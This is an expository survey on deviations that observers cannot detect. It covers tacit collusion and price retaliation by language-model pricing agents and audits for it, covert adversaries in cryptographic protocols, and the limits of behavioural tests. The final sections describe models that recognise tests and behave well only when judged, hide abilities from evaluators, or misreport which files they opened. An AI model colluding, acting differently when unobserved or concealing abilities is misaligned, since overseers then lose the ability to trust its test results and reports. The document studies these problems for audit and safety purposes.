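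The seller can lose revenue without the pair gaining. Suppose an outsider always bids €90 and the object is worth €100 to both members of the pair. At least one of them beats €90 in 19% of auctions when they bid independently, but in only 10% when their bids are identical. Their combined profit falls from €0.93 to €0.50 per auction. Groups of two to five bidders gained in every configuration tested in the study's simulations, but the outsiders' bids in those simulations also varied unpredictably.

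It is less clear whether a regret audit would catch the pair. A bidder who knows z could earn more by following it only halfway, so the pair does have regret. But honest bidders whose bids contain random noise also have regret, and in the simulations they had more. With moderate noise, honest bidders' regret was about 0.008, where the object is worth between 0 and 1, and strong coordination reduced it to about 0.002. An audit could therefore fail the pair only by insisting on almost no regret, which would fail the noisy honest bidders too. This conclusion rests on simulations, without a general proof, and assumes that the unexplained part of honest bids is really noise, when it could be a sensible response to information the auditor lacks.

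### Do two copies of one model bid alike?

The study tested twenty models from nineteen developers to find out whether language models produce this pattern without a secret key. Each model received three sets of instructions, making sixty agents, and every agent bid on the same 200 artificial trading orders. An auditor then predicted each agent's bids from features of the orders, such as size and urgency, and checked whether the prediction errors for pairs of agents were correlated.

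The result depends on how much information the auditor has. If an auditor ignores urgency, two agents that both bid more for urgent orders will seem to be coordinating. The study therefore used three auditors. The strictest used all six features available to the agents, allowed for interactions between those features, and measured its errors only on orders it had not used to fit its predictions.

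| Auditor | Two agents using the same model | Two agents using different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with interactions | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

Under the strictest auditor, the correlation between agents built on different models disappears, but the correlation between agents that share a model stays positive (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). The same-model correlation ranges from +0.17 to −0.05 across developers.

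A correlation of 0.053 between two bids is so small that the seller would hardly notice it. If the bids are independent and normally distributed, the higher one exceeds the mean bid by an average of 0.564 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.053, the average is 0.549.

The table's figures also come from one setting of the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness a model adds to its answers. The study tried five temperatures, and under the strictest auditor the correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero only at a temperature of 0.3. The evidence for an overall trend is stronger, since the correlation fell from about 0.07 to about zero as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.4 (p = 0.002 in a permutation test). A regulator could in principle require a high temperature, but raising the temperature also made the bids more erratic. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o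 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may behave differently.

Different models agree far more when they make forecasts than when they bid. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* explains the difference by noting that a forecast has a right answer, which all competent models approach, while a bid does not. But part of the correlation would arise anyway, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

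Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much such findings depend on the null hypothesis. Earlier studies had concluded that language models agree on test answers more often than their accuracy would explain. When Jo and colleagues allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null hypothesis can explain any pattern of agreement, so an auditor who accepts every possible hidden common cause as an honest explanation will never find coordination.

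How similar models seem also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, those models did not seem unusually alike, because their shared mistakes made the questions look hard. The similarity appeared as the researchers added models from other developers. If most bidders in a market used one model, an auditor could likewise mistake the model's habits for features of the market.

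If sharing a model does make bids move together, this could happen without anyone intending it. Two companies could each choose the best model available, write their own instructions and bid in good faith. A court would find no agreement between them, and they might not even know they were using the same model. The model's supplier might benefit instead of the companies, because it determines how closely its customers' bids move together.

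### What honest bidders look like on Ethereum

An auditor who can see both bidders' records can detect coordination much more easily. In simulations, a test that compared each pair's bids detected it reliably. The smallest correlation the test could detect half the time was about 3.1 divided by the square root of the number of auctions, which is 0.22 after 200 auctions and 0.022 after 20,000. By that rule, a correlation of 0.053 would take around 3,400 auctions to detect half the time.

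However, the simulations assumed that honest bidders were independent of one another. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* checked this assumption against a real market. Many of Ethereum's proposers auction the right to assemble their blocks. Specialists called builders bid for it, and the auction records are public. The study analysed 77,684 bids that 39 builders made over 24 days.

After removing what public information could explain, the study found that 5% of pairs of bidders had a correlation of about 0.91 or more. A test that may flag only 5% of honest pairs would therefore have to ignore any correlation below that level. Much of this high correlation comes from operators who lawfully bid under several names. Excluding pairs known to belong to the same operator lowered the threshold to 0.81, and also excluding pairs that bid at nearly the same time lowered it to 0.50. Even 0.50 is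 about 20 times the threshold that chance alone would require after 20,000 auctions.

Collecting more data would not solve this problem. For 55 pairs of builders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, the study compared results from 100 of those auctions with results from 3,000. The correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the top 5% of observed correlations fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Uncertainty about honest behaviour similarly protects the undetectable Bitcoin miner.

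The study estimates how much a group could take while staying below the threshold. Two builders could take 0.5% of the proposers' revenue at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.9% at about 0.91. Five builders could take 4.6% and 10.6% at the same thresholds. The study compares these amounts with the price increases that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports from experiments with pricing agents. Two identical agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one agent optimized only for the short term and to 7% when one had less data.

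The comparison is loose. Only the larger groups of builders come near those figures, and they would need correlations close to the threshold, about ten times higher than those the language models showed. Ethereum's builders also don't run language models, so the argument combines evidence from two different settings. In addition, the study counts pairs as honest if nobody has shown otherwise. If some of them were colluding, the true correlation among honest pairs would be lower and the test could be stricter.

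Five pairs of bidder names in the data bid almost identically, with correlations up to 0.992, and hardly ever outbid each other. A test for coordination would flag these pairs first, but a single operator ran each pair. The study therefore suggests that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to distinguish conspiracy from shared ownership. On the day it examined, 40 names competed to be the top bidder. By the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, this was equivalent to about 15 bidders of equal size. Grouping the names by known operator reduced that to between four and five. The operators were known for only half of the builders active that day, so the true number may be lower.

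Independent competitors would be harder to count in a market of language-model agents, because neither the number of companies nor the number of model suppliers shows how many agents act independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links similar mistakes to a shared developer and a shared base architecture. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), even models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. An auditor would have to measure how similarly the models behave in that particular market.

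### Forcing an agent to cut its price

A cartel holds together because its members would punish anyone who undercut the others. Observers can see that pricing agents are keeping their prices high, but while no agent undercuts the others, the prices don't show whether any of them would respond. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised an audit that tests this by making one agent cut its price and recording what happens.

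The researchers pause a simulated market and copy everything in it, including the agents' notes and the random numbers they will use next. In the copy, they lower one agent's price for a single period, then let both versions continue. Suppose both firms charge €1.81 and the researchers cut one firm's price to €1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge €1.63 in the copy and €1.81 in the original, a response of 1 euro per euro of the cut.

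In this market, a firm that cares only about today's profit will lower its price by 29 to 44 cents for each euro a rival cuts. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the rival's cut is unprofitable. Any pricing rule that has this effect counts, whether or not the agent means to punish.

Several controls guard against false conclusions:

- Copies with no price cut show how far two runs diverge by accident. Models on Tran and Yu's own servers gave the same answer in both copies 94–98% of the time. OpenAI's models, which follow the fixed random numbers only approximately, did so 23–45% of the time, which adds noise to the results but no bias.
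- Some agents receive instructions to care only about the current period. They have no reason to punish anyone, so their behaviour shows what ordinary responses look like.
- Multiplying all costs and prices by ten should not change a sensible strategy. An agent that always adds 50 cents to its cost gives itself away, because it still adds 50 cents when everything costs ten times as much.
- Agents with instructions to punish show whether the audit can detect punishment at all. One such pair cut prices by €1.72 per euro of the original cut.

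### Equal profits, different strategies

Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for profitable choices. Each unit cost €1 to make. The competitive price was about €1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about €1.92. They trained separate versions against different rivals, then paired each version with a copy of itself. The table gives the first run of each kind, with profits and gains in multiples of one period's competitive profit.

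| Rival during training | Price | Profit | Response to a 10% cut (per euro) | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | €1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | €2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often undercuts | €2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The pairs in the last two rows charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, but only the last pair enforces that price. The agents in the other pair learned against a rival that copied their last price, so they found undercutting unprofitable. That rival never cut its price first, so they never learned to respond to a cut. When they face each other, they keep their prices high, although either could profit by cutting. The agents in the last pair learned against a rival that often undercut them, and they came to copy its latest price. When they face each other, this copying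 deters large cuts.

Nobody could use their normal records to tell these pairs apart, since the prices never move. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, both again charged €2, and the audit correctly identified which one would respond to a price cut.

The enforcement is weak. Because €2 is more than a monopolist would charge, cuts of up to 5% are profitable even when the rival matches them. A 10% cut first earns the cheater 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, and the rival's matching cut then costs it 0.434. If the two firms keep taking turns charging the lower price, the cut is unprofitable only for a firm that values next period's profit at more than 91% of this period's. Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times with different random numbers. Seven of the resulting pairs kept prices high, but only four enforced them, two of those narrowly.

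None of these agents learned to start a price war, although a war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned more than matching its cuts. They tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities per run. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war during training, all four agents trained this way learned to use it, but three used it mainly in situations like those where they had learned it. One started a price war if the market had been at the monopoly price before the cut, but only matched the same cut if the price had been €2. An auditor who tested that agent only at its usual price would have missed the price war.

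### Prompted agents and the limits of the audit

Most companies would probably give an existing model instructions instead of training their own. Among the pricing agents Tran and Yu tested this way, only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, punished rivals' price cuts without being told to. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm interested only in current profit would lower its price by 37 cents for every euro its rival cut. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

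Tran and Yu then rebuilt one of the two cartel-like sessions, kept the agents' written plans, and told the agents to consider only the current period. The instruction to match any cut remained in the plans, but the response fell to 40 cents for each euro cut. This suggests that the agent had been matching cuts for future profits, although the check covers only four price cuts in one session.

Other models reached high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. A pair of Qwen3-8B agents charged far more than a monopolist would and earned less than competitive firms would. When all costs and prices were multiplied by ten, the same model charged about the monopoly price. A regulator who looked only at prices might mistake these agents' poor pricing for collusion.

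The audit needs a market that someone can copy. For agents already in use, an auditor would have to build a replica or compare similar real markets, which gives less precise results. A cut that lasts one period may not reveal a strategy that punishes only repeated cuts. A strong response also does not prove that an agent is guarding against undercutting in particular. Q-learning agents cut their prices by €1.27 for each euro a rival cuts, but they cut them by almost as much when a rival raises its price.

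The audit would also miss the bidders who follow a shared random number. They don't react to each other, so forcing one to change its bid wouldn't change the other's next bid. Comparing the two bidders' records could expose them, at least in a market where honest bids are nearly independent.

### What the agents write

Unlike older pricing software, language models can write out their reasoning, which a regulator might check for signs of collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models and found no clear relation between how accurately a model's reasoning described its behaviour and how collusive its pricing was. They conclude that reading the reasoning cannot be the only safeguard.

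Tran and Yu's results are similar. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but open models that mentioned them in up to 16% of responses never retaliated. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), half the markets with DeepSeek agents settled near the competitive price and half well above it, and the agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion.

A pricing agent's notes can influence the prices it sets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues reset pricing agents to an earlier point and replaced their notes with worries about a price war. The agents then charged more than they had the first time.

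Garra also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to test ways of lowering prices. A warning in the agents' instructions helped only partly. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a competitor that set its prices at random pushed them below the benchmark for that market. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers but only 3% above it with five. Damages based on high prices would not affect bidders whose individual bids are already competitive. A remedy for them would have to break the link between the bids, for instance by having competitors use models that behave differently.

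## Cryptographic protocols in which nobody is assumed to be honest

The bidders, sellers and miners described so far deviated to earn more money. In secure multiparty computation, several people want to calculate something from their private data without showing it to one another. The unfair reward for a cheat is learning more than the result.

Suppose Mia, Leo and Zoe want to know their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and privately sends one to each of the other two. They use only the last five digits of any sum, so 103,000 counts as 3,000.

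| | Held by Mia | Held by Leo | Held by Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's salary (3,000) | 61,200 | 27,500 | 14,300 |
| Leo's salary (4,000) | 8,100 | 45,900 | 50,000 |
| Zoe's salary (5,000) | 92,400 | 70,600 | 42,000 |
| Subtotal | 61,700 | 44,000 | 6,300 |

They announce the subtotals, which add up to 12,000, so the average is 4,000. The number Leo gets from Mia is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99,999, whatever she earns, so he learns nothing about her salary from it.

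Leo can still subtract his own salary from the total and learn that his colleagues earn 8,000 between them. No protocol can prevent that, because it follows from the total. Cryptographers therefore compare a protocol with an ideal arrangement in which everyone gives their number to a trusted accountant, who announces only the result. The protocol is secure if nobody can learn or change anything that they couldn't with the accountant. By this standard, a protocol can be secure even if people can enter false salaries, because they could also lie to the accountant.

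### Whom the protocol has to trust

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes the two traditional models of misbehaviour. In the semi-honest model, parties follow the rules but study everything they receive, while in the malicious model they may deviate in any way.

The salary protocol is secure against semi-honest participants but not against malicious ones. Leo could wait for the other two subtotals, work out the true total, and announce 45,500 instead of 44,000 to bring the average to exactly 4,500. His colleagues couldn't tell, because 45,500 is what he would have announced if he earned 5,500. With the accountant, he would have to choose his lie before hearing anything. Making everyone commit to a subtotal before anyone opens theirs, as with sealed bids in an auction, would remove this advantage.

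A general method can convert any protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties into one that is secure against malicious ones. *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round Secure Two-Party Computation* explains that the method includes a joint coin toss, so that participants don't simply pick their own random numbers.

But even these stronger protocols usually assume that only some participants misbehave and that the rest follow the rules exactly. *MPC with Friends and Foes*, by Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, points out that the classical definitions don't restrict what honest parties learn about each other, so it doesn't count as a breach of privacy if one honest party learns another's private input.

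In *Secure Computation with Honest-Looking Parties*, Canetti and Ostrovsky (1999) asked what happens when no participant is assumed to be honest. A participant can deviate with impunity if the deviation looks exactly like honest conduct, so Canetti and Ostrovsky allowed every participant to do this. Some participants may be malicious, and the rest are honest-looking, which means they may do anything the others can't tell from following the rules.

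Cryptographers had believed that secure computation under these conditions would be hard or even impossible. Canetti and Ostrovsky proved that it is possible for any function computable in polynomial time. They assume that the participants have secure channels and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions.

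### Why a promise to erase data fails

Suppose the three colleagues agree to delete the numbers they exchanged as soon as they know the average. Leo and Zoe secretly keep copies. A year later, an intruder breaks into their computers and recovers Mia's old salary from the copies and the announced subtotals, without touching her computer.

Mia had no way to check the promise to delete the numbers, since a participant who copied them first would send exactly the same messages. Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996) explain in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* that inspecting the software wouldn't help either, because a separate device could copy everything the program stores. People may also keep data without meaning to. Operating systems often mark memory as free without wiping it, and some take regular snapshots in case of a crash.

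Earlier protocols relied on erasing data to deal with an intruder who chooses whom to attack while the protocol is running. To prove that an intruder learns nothing improper, cryptographers show that someone who didn't know the private data could have fabricated everything the intruder sees. This becomes difficult if the intruder records encrypted messages and later breaks into the sender's computer, because the fabricated messages must then match the sender's records. With ordinary encryption, nobody can pass off an encrypted 0 as an encrypted 1. If all senders erase the details of how they encrypted each message, the intruder finds no records to compare.

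Canetti and colleagues solved the problem without erasure by designing a form of encryption in which a fabricator can create messages that can later be opened as either 0 or 1. Protocols that use it remain secure even if everybody keeps a complete record, as long as the intruder controls fewer than a third of the participants, or fewer than half with standard modifications.

### Random choices with a hidden purpose

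Keeping records is the mildest deviation that nobody can detect. A participant can also make a "random" choice in a way that gives them secret knowledge. This can happen in oblivious transfer, a standard protocol in which a sender has two secret bits and a receiver may learn one of them without revealing which. The sender publishes a function f that shuffles a large set of numbers. Anybody can compute f, but only the sender can reverse it.

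1. The receiver picks two random numbers, x₁ and x₂. To get the first secret, the receiver sends f(x₁) and x₂.
2. The sender reverses f on both numbers, uses each answer to scramble the corresponding secret, and sends back both scrambled secrets.
3. The receiver already knows that reversing f(x₁) gives x₁, and can unscramble the first secret. The second stays hidden because the receiver can't reverse f on x₂.

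A dishonest receiver sends f(x₁) and f(x₂) instead, and can then unscramble both secrets. Because f only shuffles the numbers, f(x₂) is exactly as random as x₂. The sender's view therefore has the same distribution whether or not the receiver cheats, and no test of the messages can detect the deviation. The receiver gains the unfair reward by unscrambling the secrets, which happens out of the sender's sight.

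Canetti and colleagues also found that such choices defeat the usual method of proof. Suppose a protocol tells each participant only to publish a random number. A participant could secretly choose a number r and use a private bit to decide whether to publish f₀(r) or f₁(r). Both results are equally random, so the published number reveals nothing. But an intruder who later reads the participant's notes will expect them to explain that number. A fabricator who published it without knowing the bit would need one explanation that uses f₀ and another that uses f₁, and for suitable pairs of functions it is infeasible to find both.

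If such pairs of functions exist, the same problem arises for every non-trivial protocol, even with perfectly secure channels. The usual method of proof then can't establish security against an intruder who chooses victims during the protocol. There may still be no attack, since an intruder who reads the notes learns the private bit anyway.

### Making hidden choices checkable

Canetti and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by having a trusted dealer act before the protocol starts. The dealer gives each participant a string of random bits to use for all their random choices, and splits a copy of the string among the other participants. They can reconstruct the string by combining all their pieces, but if even one piece is missing, the rest reveal nothing about it.

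The others could now check every choice a participant made. In a group that used oblivious transfer, they could work out which x₂ the receiver should have sent and see that the receiver had sent f(x₂) instead. Participants who will not risk exposure must therefore use their strings as instructed. The only way they can still deviate is by keeping records, which the special encryption already makes harmless.

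The other parties never need to run the check, but each participant must believe the others might. Canetti and colleagues distinguish honest-looking parties, who would pass any outside test, from "weakly honest" ones, who look honest only to the other parties during the protocol. A weakly honest receiver who knows there will be no audit can ignore the dealer's string.

Canetti and Ostrovsky don't list a dealer among the conditions for their 1999 theorem. Their guarantee doesn't hide what the computed result itself reveals, and it can't force anyone to supply a true salary. It also doesn't cover an uncorrupted participant who is willing to take a small risk of being caught.

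### Cheats who weigh the risk

Many real cheats take risks. Aumann and Lindell introduced the concept of covert adversaries, who are willing to cheat but would rather not be caught. Their examples include companies that fear bad publicity and candidates for president of a country club.

They first considered defining a covert adversary as one whose messages nobody can feasibly tell from honest ones, but rejected this definition for several reasons. A cheat's messages can differ in distribution from honest ones without any single run proving it, as with the dice player's sixes. The honest parties may also not know which test to use, and if the protocol included a test, the cheat could prepare for it. The definition also wouldn't cover a cheat who accepted a one-in-a-million risk of being caught, even if that cheat learned everyone's data every time.

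Aumann and Lindell therefore require the protocol to detect cheating, whatever strategy the cheat uses. If a strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least εp, where ε, the deterrence factor, is between 0 and 1. The requirement scales with p because somebody who cheats in only 1% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of them. The protocol must also have a negligible chance of accusing an honest party.

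Conduct counts as cheating only if it achieves something that would be impossible with the trusted accountant. Using a pseudorandom generator instead of true coin tosses breaks the rules, but it isn't cheating in this sense because the party gains nothing by it.

### What the penalty must be

Suppose the information is worth G to a cheat, and being caught costs P. In the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three versions of covert security, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. If the protocol catches cheats with probability exactly ε, the average payoff from cheating is

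(1 − ε)G − εP

Cheating is profitable when (1 − ε)G is greater than εP, where ε is the chance of being caught, G is the gain from cheating undetected, and P is the penalty. With a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of being caught, a cheat expects to gain 90 and lose a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must be at least 900 to remove the profit.

In the middle version, a cheater who is caught keeps the information, so cheating brings a net gain on average when G is greater than εP. The table shows the penalty needed to cancel a gain of 100.

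| Chance of being caught (ε) | Caught cheat learns nothing | Caught cheat keeps the information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 11 | 111 |

Under the weakest version, a cheat can also learn something about the others' data before deciding whether to attack. Suppose the data are worth 1,000 in one run out of ten and nothing otherwise. A cheat who must decide blindly gains 100 per attack on average, so with a 10% chance of being caught, a penalty of 1,000 is enough to cancel the gain. A cheat who can pick the valuable runs gains 1,000 per attack, so the penalty would have to be 10,000.

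The penalty also depends on whether outsiders believe the accusation. In the basic version of covert security, the victim knows who cheated but can't prove it to a judge. Later protocols give the victim a certificate to publish as proof. The certificate doesn't reveal the victim's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party.

### Checking all copies but one

Aumann and Lindell built their protocol on an earlier one by Andrew Yao, in which one party encrypts a calculation and the other carries it out without seeing the first party's data. Yao's protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties. A malicious first party could encrypt a different calculation, such as one that outputs the other party's salary.

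In the simplest version that Aumann and Lindell describe, the sender prepares two encrypted copies of the calculation. The receiver picks one at random for the sender to open, checks it, and uses the other. Because the sender doesn't know in advance which copy the receiver will pick, a sender who has tampered with one is caught half the time. With ten copies, the receiver checks nine, and the chance of catching a single bad copy rises to 90%.

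The sender could also attack the keys that the receiver needs to enter their data. If the sender supplied a faulty key for one value of a bit, the receiver's complaint, or lack of one, would reveal the bit. The protocol therefore splits each bit into m random pieces. With ℓ copies of the calculation, the deterrence factor is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three pieces give ε = 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, while ten of each give about 0.9. This took much less computation and communication than full protection. A protocol against malicious parties that Aumann and Lindell used for comparison needed both roughly in proportion to a security setting of at least 680, although researchers thought 160 might be enough.

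If the receiver asks a cheat to open a bad copy, the cheat might claim that their computer has crashed. Aumann and Lindell let the protocol treat stopping halfway as cheating. They argue that honest parties can save every message to disk and resume after a crash, so an unrecoverable failure at the critical moment would be very suspicious. They also give a stricter definition under which nobody is accused merely for stopping, but meeting it requires a less efficient form of oblivious transfer.

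### Harmless deviations or risky ones

Canetti and Ostrovsky ensure that hidden deviations do no harm, while Aumann and Lindell's covert security makes harmful deviations likely to be caught. The two approaches have much the same effect on a party who won't risk exposure. If ε is 1/2 and a cheat accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance of detection, the cheat can succeed at most about twice in a million runs. Only the threat of a penalty deters bolder cheats under covert security, and a cheat who decides that the data are worth that risk may get everything. In the strongest version of covert security, if ε is 1, every attempt fails and the guarantee is the same as security against malicious parties.

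The approaches also differ in their assumptions about who is honest. Aumann and Lindell assume that uncorrupted parties are fully honest and delete whatever the protocol tells them to delete. A deterrence factor of 90% would not protect Mia from the copies that Leo and Zoe kept, because every message they sent during the protocol was correct.

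## AI models judged only by their behaviour

Canetti and colleagues could make hidden choices checkable because a cryptographic protocol specifies exactly what an honest participant would send. Nobody has such a specification for a language model, because most requests have many acceptable answers. Developers and outside testers therefore judge a model mainly by what it does on the tasks they give it.

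During training, an AI model's reward is a score. A program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Later, good test results can bring approval and a wider release. Weak results can be rewarded too, since a developer may release a model with fewer safeguards if it fails tests for dangerous skills. A model that behaves well only where somebody judges it gets the same scores as one that behaves well everywhere, so it can gain only through what the observer doesn't see. This can happen without intent, because training can produce behaviour that happens to depend on cues found only in tests.

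### What a finite test can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when good behaviour in tests shows that a model would behave well everywhere. Any set of tests covers a finite number of conversations, even if testers add unusual situations, as Tran and Yu did by forcing price cuts. The model may also recognise a test, which here means only that its behaviour depends on something that differs between tests and ordinary use. The paper's theorem applies whether this dependence is an accident of training or serves some purpose.

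Take a model that behaves well everywhere and another that behaves identically in every conversation the tests cover but differently elsewhere. The probability that testers record a particular conversation is

P(conversation) = Σ_z P(z | test) ∏_t P(oₜ | past) π(aₜ | past, oₜ, z)

where oₜ is the tester's message at step t, aₜ is the model's reply, z is whatever the model picks up about the test, and π is the probability of the reply. Both models have the same π throughout the tested conversations, and the testers treat them alike, so the two probabilities are equal. No analysis of the results can therefore tell the two models apart. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated with a small language model that behaviour of this kind is possible in practice.

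The proof is short because the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, including that the second model exists. The proof would work even if that model couldn't recognise tests and merely misbehaved on inputs that nobody tried. Recognition matters because without it, testers could catch the misbehaviour by using ordinary tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If testers draw 300 of these tasks at random and the model can't tell it is being tested, they have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, they may see no misbehaviour even in a million tasks.

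The easier the tests are to recognise, the more the model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the model's inputs carry about which setting it is in. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I). There is also a simpler limit. If tests and real tasks are equally common, and the best possible guess from the same inputs identifies the setting with probability a, the distance is at most 2a − 1. For example, if the best guess is right 55% of the time, no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests.

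Ten percentage points may still be too many. Suppose one real task in ten contains a detail that tests never reproduce. The best guess about whether a task is real or a test would be right only 55% of the time, but a model that misbehaved only on tasks with that detail would never misbehave in a test. Testers could train a separate program to tell tests from real tasks, but its success rate would give only a minimum for how well the two can be told apart, because the model might respond to a difference the program misses.

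### Three shades and six

Tests of ability have a related limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes evaluators and models by which inputs they can tell apart. Suppose six grey cards are numbered from lightest to darkest. The evaluator can distinguish only three shades, so cards 1 and 2 both look light, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 and 6 dark. One model can distinguish all six cards, while another can distinguish only two shades, cards 1–3 and cards 4–6.

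In Mahran's "echo test", the evaluator shows a card, and the model must answer with a card that looks the same to the evaluator.

| Card shown | What the evaluator sees | Six-shade model's answer | Two-shade model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Light | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Medium | 3 | 1 (fails) |
| 4 | Medium | 3 | 6 (fails) |
| 5 | Dark | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | Dark | 5 | 6 |

The six-shade model passes with only three different answers. A model that distinguished only three shades could give the same answers, so they don't reveal the finer ability. The two-shade model's weakness does show, because it has to answer cards 2 and 3 alike, and no card looks both light and medium to the evaluator.

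For the general proof, let A(s) be what the evaluator perceives when shown input s, and B(s) what the model perceives. Suppose the model separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates. Then B(s) determines A(s), so some rule h gives A(s) = h(B(s)). For each of the evaluator's possible perceptions x, the model chooses one answer r(x) that the evaluator perceives as x. It answers s with r(h(B(s))), which the evaluator perceives as

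A(r(h(B(s)))) = h(B(s)) = A(s)

The model therefore passes on every input. Its answer depends only on A(s), so a model that can distinguish only what the evaluator can distinguish could have given the same answer.

Suppose the evaluator distinguishes two inputs s and t, so A(s) and A(t) differ, but the model gives both the same answer, y. To pass on both, the model would need A(y) to equal both A(s) and A(t), which is impossible. An evaluator who tries every input will therefore find a failure.

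A pass therefore shows only the minimum that a model can distinguish. A failure doesn't show that the model distinguishes fewer shades than the evaluator. A model that confused cards 2 and 3 but separated all the others would fail, even though it would distinguish five shades and the evaluator only three.

Mahran considers an evaluator who tries every input and treats any failure as a sign that a model is hiding an ability. This rule flags every honest model that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions, but never flags a model that can distinguish more than three shades and answers as if it could distinguish only three. For these two groups, the rule has a false-positive rate of 100% and zero power. Researchers who tested it only on models that were hiding something might not notice the problem, because some of those models would fail by mistake and be flagged. Mahran therefore recommends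 including honestly weak models in any trial of a concealment detector.

A model must be able to distinguish two questions with different answers to get both right, but it may distinguish them and still answer badly. For example, a program that simply returns the card it receives passes the echo test without being good at anything. Asking a model whether it can distinguish two cards doesn't help much, because a behavioural test can expose a false "yes" but can't refute a false "no". A safety argument that uses behavioural tests alone to show that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

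### Second observers and independent records

A second observer adds information only if it can tell apart inputs that the first observer confuses. Suppose the second observer can't tell card 2 from card 3 or card 4 from card 5, but separates all other pairs. The first observer can separate those two pairs, so together they distinguish all six cards. A second observer who sees the same three shades as the first would add nothing. Asking one language model to grade an answer several times has the same weakness, and different models add little if they make the same mistakes.

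With both observers present, a cooperative six-shade model can prove that it distinguishes all six cards. A six-shade model that still gives only three answers fails, because the second observer sees the difference between cards 1 and 2, but a real three-shade model fails in the same way. The observers can therefore certify more ability than before, but they still can't tell a weak model from a capable one that holds back.

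Evidence outside the model's control can catch some false reports. Suppose a model reports which file it opened, and a log that it can't alter records only the folder. If files 1 and 2 are in one folder and file 3 is in another, a model that opened file 1 can report file 2 without contradicting the log, but not file 3. Mahran proves that, in general, a model can pass off one situation as another exactly when all the sources it doesn't control read the same in both and the source it does control reads differently.

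This requires the evaluator to compare the sources, as the buyer would have to compare the farmer's harvest reports with the rainfall records. The other sources must also stay accurate whatever the model does. A model's written reasoning is not an independent source, because the model writes it along with the answer. Measurements of a model's internal activity can be independent to the extent that the model can't shape that activity. If these measurements differ between two inputs, the model distinguishes the inputs, but if they match, the model may still distinguish them in a way the measurement is too coarse to detect.

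### Random answers and imperfect knowledge

The proof assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a coarse model can pass by luck. Suppose the two-shade model answers cards 4 and 5 with a medium card with probability p and otherwise with a dark one. It passes on both with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If the evaluator shows each card five times, the model passes all ten trials with probability at most (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. Repetition therefore largely restores the evaluator's ability to expose a coarser model, but it doesn't expose the finer one, which could also answer at random, with the same frequencies as a coarser model.

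The assumption that the evaluator tries every input is harder to satisfy. An evaluator can test all six cards in six trials, but nobody can try every possible prompt. An evaluator who skipped cards 3 and 4 would pass the two-shade model in the table. Mahran does not calculate how many inputs an evaluator must try to find a pair that the model confuses.

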